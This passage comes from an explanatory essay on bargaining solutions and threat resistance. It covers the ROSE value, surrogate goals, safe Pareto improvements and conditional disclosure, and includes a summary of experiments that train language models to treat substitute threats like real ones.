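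One alternative is to use a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. The vendors would again start from $300 and $100, and the button would not help Vendor 2 if pressing it cost even a little. In Chicken, however, both pure equilibria already yield the highest possible total of 4, so the drivers have no extra gains to share and still have to settle who swerves.

A reader raised a different objection based on UDT and FDT. An agent that chooses policies can decide in advance what it will do if bargaining fails, so a harsh fallback is not necessarily an absurd hypothetical. The reader suggested using whatever would really happen after a breakdown as the fallback, but admitted that nobody can observe this outcome if the players always reach agreement.

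### How the ROSE value works

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two players, it is the average result of two imagined negotiations, one led by each player.

The leader chooses an action, assuming that the follower will respond selfishly unless paid just enough to do something different, and works out the most the leader could earn this way. The follower then proposes the plan with the highest total payoff, gives the leader the amount the leader worked out, and keeps the rest.

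For the vendors, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If Vendor 1 leads, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 there too, so Vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport instead. Vendor 1 gets $580 and Vendor 2 gets $100.
2. If Vendor 2 leads, it goes to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $300 there, so Vendor 2 would have to pay it $60 to go to the airport, which would leave Vendor 2 with $140. Vendor 1 then proposes the $680 plan, gives Vendor 2 its $140, and keeps $540.
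3. The averages are $560 for Vendor 1 and $120 for Vendor 2. In practice, Vendor 1 sells at the beach and pays Vendor 2 $40.

This payment is much smaller than the $160 under the coco value. By moving from the airport to the beach, Vendor 2 gains only $20 but costs Vendor 1 $300, and the coco value gives Vendor 2 credit for that damage.

The same result follows from a version of Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose each vendor thinks the fair outcome is the one where they lead. Vendor 1 then refuses to let Vendor 2 have more than $100, and Vendor 2 refuses to let Vendor 1 have more than $540. These limits leave $40 of the $680 unclaimed, and splitting it equally gives Vendor 1 $560 and Vendor 2 $120.

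Pressing the button no longer lets Vendor 2 extract more, because it lowers both the total and Vendor 1's best selfish payoff by $200.

| Standard, with side payments | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 2 with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash 1950, disagreement point fixed at 300, 100** | 440 | 240 | 240 |
| **Nash 1953** | 440 | 240 | 340 |
| **Coco value** | 440 | 240 | 340 |
| **ROSE value** | 560 | 120 | 120 |

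### What the proofs cover

Diffractor proves that buttons like this never change the ROSE value, however many players there are. The proof covers any button that a player can press without losing any payoff and that destroys a fixed amount of someone's payoff whatever else happens. The players also reach the highest possible total payoff, and each gets at least as much as they could guarantee alone.

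The uniqueness proof covers a narrower class of games, in which one player can only make payments and the other chooses what to do. If a solution has the properties just described, ignores duplicate actions, and never penalises the second player for having more options, it must give that player exactly what they could earn by acting selfishly. Diffractor has no proof for general two-player games that relies only on such natural assumptions.

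Diffractor also concedes that the ROSE value does not resist every threat. Suppose Vendor 2's button destroys $200 only if Vendor 1 is at the beach. When Vendor 2 leads, it can go to the beach and threaten to press the button. Vendor 1 would then earn $100 at the beach but $240 at the airport, so it would go to the airport. Vendor 2 would get $200 without paying anything, which raises its ROSE value from $120 to $150. A button that destroyed $10,000 would earn it no more, because the reward depends on what the threatener can gain, not on how much the victim would lose.

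A reader's objection concerns the case where the uniqueness proof applies. A baker has a loaf that he can give to a customer or throw away. Since he gains nothing by throwing it away, under the ROSE value he gets nothing for it, or one cent if he needs an incentive to hand it over. If he negotiates before baking and the ingredients cost $1, he gets $1.01, a profit of only one cent.

Under the coco value, the baker and the customer would share the value of the loaf equally. Mathematically, the baker's threat to throw the loaf away is a threat to withhold something at no cost to himself. The ROSE value treats this the same as a threat to destroy something the customer already has, so it protects the customer from extortion but also leaves the baker without an ordinary share of the gains from trade.

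When the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that every game has one. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose among the solutions, but a critic replied that the second round could lead back to the same set.

Other readers doubted that bargaining theory should be designed to resist threats at all. One argued that threats seem ugly because people care about each other and already live under moral agreements, and that neither fact shows that the coco value is the wrong ideal.

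All these standards also depend on players reporting their preferences honestly. As Shlomi points out, a method that always finds an efficient agreement gives players a reason to lie. Suppose Vendor 2 would earn $100 when both vendors are at the beach but claims it would earn $200. The coco value then gives it $290 instead of $240, and the ROSE value gives it $200 instead of $120.

### Agents with different standards

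Choosing a standard does not help much if the other side has chosen a different one. Suppose Vendor 1 uses the ROSE value and Vendor 2 demands the $240 it would get under the coco value. Vendor 1 thinks Vendor 2 deserves $120, and a refusal would leave Vendor 2 with $100. By the formula, Vendor 1 should accept with a probability below (120 − 100)/(240 − 100), or one seventh. On average, the two vendors would then lose more than $240 of the $280 they could have gained by cooperating.

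A reader of Martín Soto's essay on commitment races proposed designing agents to reward others for openly choosing a jointly good policy. In Chicken, each player's program would first try to agree on a policy of this kind, such as the coin toss. If that failed, it would hold the opponent's average payoff slightly below what the joint policy would have given them and, within that limit, do as well as it could for itself. The opponent would then do best by choosing its part of the joint policy and making that choice easy to verify.

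Refusing unfair demands part of the time could also weaken the incentive to commit before learning about the other side. An opponent that studied the program would learn how to get the best payoff from it, and so would have no reason to avoid the information. A driver who committed early would gain nothing by making the commitment obvious.

The programs would still need compatible standards for a good policy. Suppose one aims for an even coin toss, which gives each driver 2, and the other aims for a weighted toss that gives it 3 and its opponent 1. If neither changes its target, the first keeps the second's average payoff below 2 and the second keeps the first's below 1, so their average payoffs add up to less than 3 instead of 4.

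Soto also wants agents not to yield completely, but asks why an agent should expect others to accept its idea of fairness. An opponent might instead decide to punish any standard too far from its own. Soto thinks agents could avoid many such conflicts in practice, though this still depends on their priors.

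## Making carried-out threats less harmful

An agent that refuses unfair demands part of the time will sometimes face an opponent who carries out the threat. Some proposals are meant to reduce the damage when this happens. They don't require the two sides to agree first on what is fair, and an agent can combine them with any policy for when to refuse.

### A worthless token

Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000. Pressing it costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to do it. Suppose Bob lets a representative, perhaps an AI system, decide whether to pay. He also gives it a worthless token and designs it to treat losing the token exactly like losing the $10,000. Alice can destroy the token, also for $500, so she can now threaten the token instead of the money.

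| | Alice ends with | How the representative values the result | Bob really ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative pays** | $11,000 | Like having $9,000 | $9,000 |
| **Representative refuses, Alice destroys the money** | $9,500 | Like having nothing | $0 |
| **Representative refuses, Alice destroys the token** | $9,500 | Like having nothing | $10,000 |

Suppose the representative pays 90% of the time and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. She gains $850 on average whether she threatens the money or the token. Bob loses $1,900 on average if she threatens the money, but only $900 if she threatens the token.

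In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls this kind of substitute a *surrogate goal*. In his example, an agent that fears being killed comes to care just as strongly about making sure that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. The agent may still receive threats and give in to them, but carrying out a threat to create the sphere does no real harm.

Baumann sees an advantage in surrogate goals leaving the threatener's prospects unchanged. If an agent instead commits to never paying, threateners lose income and may punish it to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at something the agent really values. He therefore suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal before trying any measure that hurts threateners.

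### What the substitution requires

Bob's plan works only under several conditions:

- Alice finds a threat against the token at least as effective as a threat against the money.
- The representative makes the same concessions to protect the token as it would have made to protect the money.
- Alice believes that the representative really cares about the token.
- Caring about the token does not change what the representative does when nobody is threatening it.

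The first condition depends on what carrying out each threat costs Alice. If destroying the token cost her $800, she would go back to threatening the money. If it cost her only $100, she would threaten the token, but she would also make threats more readily, because a threat would be worthwhile if the representative's chance of paying were above 1/11, instead of 1/3.

Bob may not know these costs. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019), the threatener privately knows how much a threat would damage her reputation or provoke other people. Suppose destroying the money costs some threateners $300 and others $700, including the effect on their reputations. If the token costs $500 to destroy, the first group will keep threatening to destroy the money, while the second group will have a threat that costs less to carry out than before.

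Bob also has to convince Alice that his representative cares about the token. If she thinks this is a trick, she will threaten the money, though Bob is then no worse off than he was without the token. Once the representative cares about the token, it has a reason to keep this secret, because the news could attract threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If Alice can simulate the representative, she might also check for herself.

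To meet the last condition, Bob can choose something that almost never comes up, like the platinum sphere, or make the representative care about the token only when someone is threatening it. But the representative then has to recognise threats, which requires distinguishing them from offers.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once the agent cares about the token, it has a reason to protect the token with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. A UDT agent would not need new goals, since it could adopt a policy of responding to threats against the token as if it cared about the token.

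### If Alice still threatens the money

If threatening the token and threatening the original goal are equally good for Alice, she has no reason to choose the token. Bob could give her one by making the token slightly easier to destroy. Another option, mentioned in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), is to make his representative slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. This has a downside if Alice ignores the token through incompetence, because Bob has then changed how his representative responds to real threats.

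Alice could also threaten both the money and the token to put more pressure on the representative. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that can be threatened with unlimited harm, such as preventing platinum spheres, with larger spheres being worse. A threatener who wants a bigger threat can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of threatening the original goal as well.

Surrogate goals also work less well when one threat puts pressure on several people. A threat to kill someone, for example, also puts pressure on relatives who want that person to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals puts pressure on only one of them, so the threatener may prefer the original threat. The family would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann does not know how they would do this.

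### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a substitute threat as they would to the original. They used 101 scenarios, most of which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the original version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the substitute version. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

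Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. So did a method that divides the task into three separate queries:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a substitute threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a new conversation, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

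In the last step, the model's input contains neither the original threat nor any mention of surrogate goals, so the fact that burning the money would harm nobody cannot make the model less likely to pay. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model for the rewriting step.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Simple instructions changed their choices by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

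The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much weaker than current ones. They could only give in or refuse, whereas a real victim might also call the police or answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements. With more options, it is less clear which response to a substitute threat corresponds to a given response to the original. The threats were also fixed in advance, so the experiment could not show whether a threatener would choose the substitute.

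### The Demand Game

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Each cell lists Aliceland's payoff first.

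| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which have the same structure as Chicken. If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war.

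The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war, for example by paying them according to the four payoffs at the top left. The representatives would then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert without an army, each country actually gets 1.

| What the representatives would have done | Original result | Result under the new instructions |
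|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so neither has to predict which row would have occurred. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The average rises from −3 to 1 if the representatives would always have gone to war, and nothing changes if they would never have done so.

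Whether countries accept an ordinary peace agreement depends on their predictions. If Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will back down, it expects a payoff of 2 and will reject an agreement that gives each country 1. If Bobbesia is equally sure that Aliceland will back down, no agreement can satisfy both, because their payoffs never add up to more than 2. Both can accept the new instructions without changing these predictions.

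Some choices between games are harder. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Nobody can say which is better for them without knowing how they would play Chicken.

### What the guarantee assumes

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other representatives do, and that removing such options does not affect how they play. They also assume that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

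The second assumption is open to doubt because names can create focal points. A representative might hesitate to order an invasion but be willing to send an unarmed leader to make the same demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their assumption covers games without such context, and that players would have to carry any context that matters over into the new game. This requirement makes a good substitute harder to find in practice.

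Each country can also protect itself against the other breaking the agreement by making its instructions conditional, as in a program game. Each representative follows the new rules if the other country's instructions match, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that broke the agreement would then get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as a program equilibrium, as long as the original play would have given each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent.

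These commitments may be hard to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise to disarm.

In the button case, only Bob changes his representative. Simply committing to never pay might not work, even if he can make commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the other side may already have committed to resisting any trick that leaves it worse off. Alice might therefore press her button if Bob announced that he would never pay, but she has no such reason to resist the token.

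There may also be several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Suppose the representatives have another way to demand the desert without an army, and if both use it, Aliceland gets the desert peacefully. Aliceland would like to replace war with that outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original replacement. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty but point out that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side demands and still benefit from avoiding war. If both insist on their favourites, however, they may still end up fighting.

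### Renegotiating after a clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who make predictions about each other that may be wrong. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting by choosing one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get nothing. Both players may still insist on their favourite slots because each is confident that the other will give way.

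DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to the players' programs. Each program has a default strategy and first works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If another outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the other, each program looks up the replacement it would accept. If the replacements match, both programs carry out that replacement, and otherwise they follow their defaults. In the example, both could replace a clash with the third slot, so each player would get 1 instead of nothing.

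Each player has an individual incentive to add this step. If the other program agrees to the same replacement, the player does at least as well as before, and otherwise the player's program acts as it would have anyway. This assumes that the other program will not treat a player worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players will add the step even in cases where they gain nothing by it.

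The players may again disagree about the replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes after reading the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Otherwise, the programs follow their defaults.

Under similar assumptions, every player can expect at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, which is that player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each player. In the Chicken game used earlier, it is −1, the payoff for swerving while the other driver goes straight. Two drivers who would have crashed and lost 100 each would therefore lose at most 1 each.

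A player can safely accept this minimum because doing so gives the other player no reason to bargain harder. Suppose the first driver adds outcomes to her set that improve her payoff but leave the other driver with only −1. No efficient outcome gives him less than that, so he gains nothing by removing her preferred outcomes from his set. If she also accepted outcomes that gave him 3, he might remove every outcome that gives him less.

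Her set also has to depend on his program. She should add the minimum only when she would otherwise get less than it. If she added it in other cases, the shared rule might choose it over something better for her.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be raised in general, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly. Two stubborn drivers could end up with −1 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both swerved.

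The proof also assumes that each player's beliefs about the other stay fixed. If drivers came to expect to lose only 1 in a crash, going straight would never be worse than swerving, so they might go straight more often. They would still get the guaranteed −1, but without renegotiation they might have got 0. Bob's token avoids this problem if his representative still fears losing the token as much as it feared losing the money.

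### Keeping the payoffs in proportion

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to keep incentives the same without giving anyone a new goal. Players choose symbolic moves, or tokens, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on those choices. The new payoffs may differ from the old ones only by a scale factor and a fixed amount, so players have no reason to become more aggressive.

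The first example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. She would normally never do so, because conceding is always worse for her than swerving. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and her 0, which raises the highest possible total payoff from 6 to 8.

| Symbolic moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first goes straight** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
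| **Only the second goes straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. If only the first driver symbolically goes straight, the second concedes and the first pays her 3. If both symbolically go straight, they can get −2 each on average by really crashing with probability 5/12 and swerving otherwise. Some crashes remain because the penalty for a clash has to stay in proportion to the other payoffs.

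The drivers can avoid even these crashes by selling a contract to an outsider. Suppose neither driver can concede, so the highest total is 6. The drivers agree that if both choose to go straight, they will actually swerve and each pay 12 to whoever holds the contract. Each driver is left with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell the contract before choosing their symbolic moves and share the proceeds.

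If a buyer expects each driver to choose straight one sixth of the time, the contract pays 24 points with probability 1/36, so it is worth two thirds of a point. At that price, each driver gains a third of a point whatever happens. The buyer must not be able to influence the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price until afterwards, in case it changes what they expect of each other. The drivers also must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

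Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements were substantially more common and more valuable with payments than with earlier methods. But payments also let the players shift gains from one to the other, which made it harder to agree on an improvement. Methods that change the representatives' goals, as in the Demand Game, tended to cause less disagreement.

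### Disclosing private information

Players may also fight because one knows something the other does not. In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied *conditional disclosure*, in which a player reveals private information only if the other has committed to using it in an acceptable way.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 3. Country A knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. Country B thinks there is a one in four chance that A is strong. A war is worth 5 to a strong A and 1 to a weak A. If B offers 5, A always accepts and B keeps 5. If B offers only 1, a weak A accepts but a strong A fights, and B averages 6.5. B therefore makes the low offer and risks a war.

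If A is strong, it could avoid the war by proving its strength, but this might mean revealing where its missiles are, and B could then destroy them. Conditional disclosure removes this danger because A's program reveals the information only if B's program is certain to use it only to choose an agreed division. For example, they might agree to give A one point more than it would get from a war.

| | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
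|---|---|---|
| **Strong A** | 5, after a war | 6 |
| **Weak A** | 1 | 2 |
| **B, on average** | 6.5 | 7 |

Both countries gain because they split what they would have lost in the war. But A must be able to prove its strength, since a weak A would otherwise claim to be strong. The countries also need to agree on how to split it, which may be as hard as choosing between safe improvements. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.
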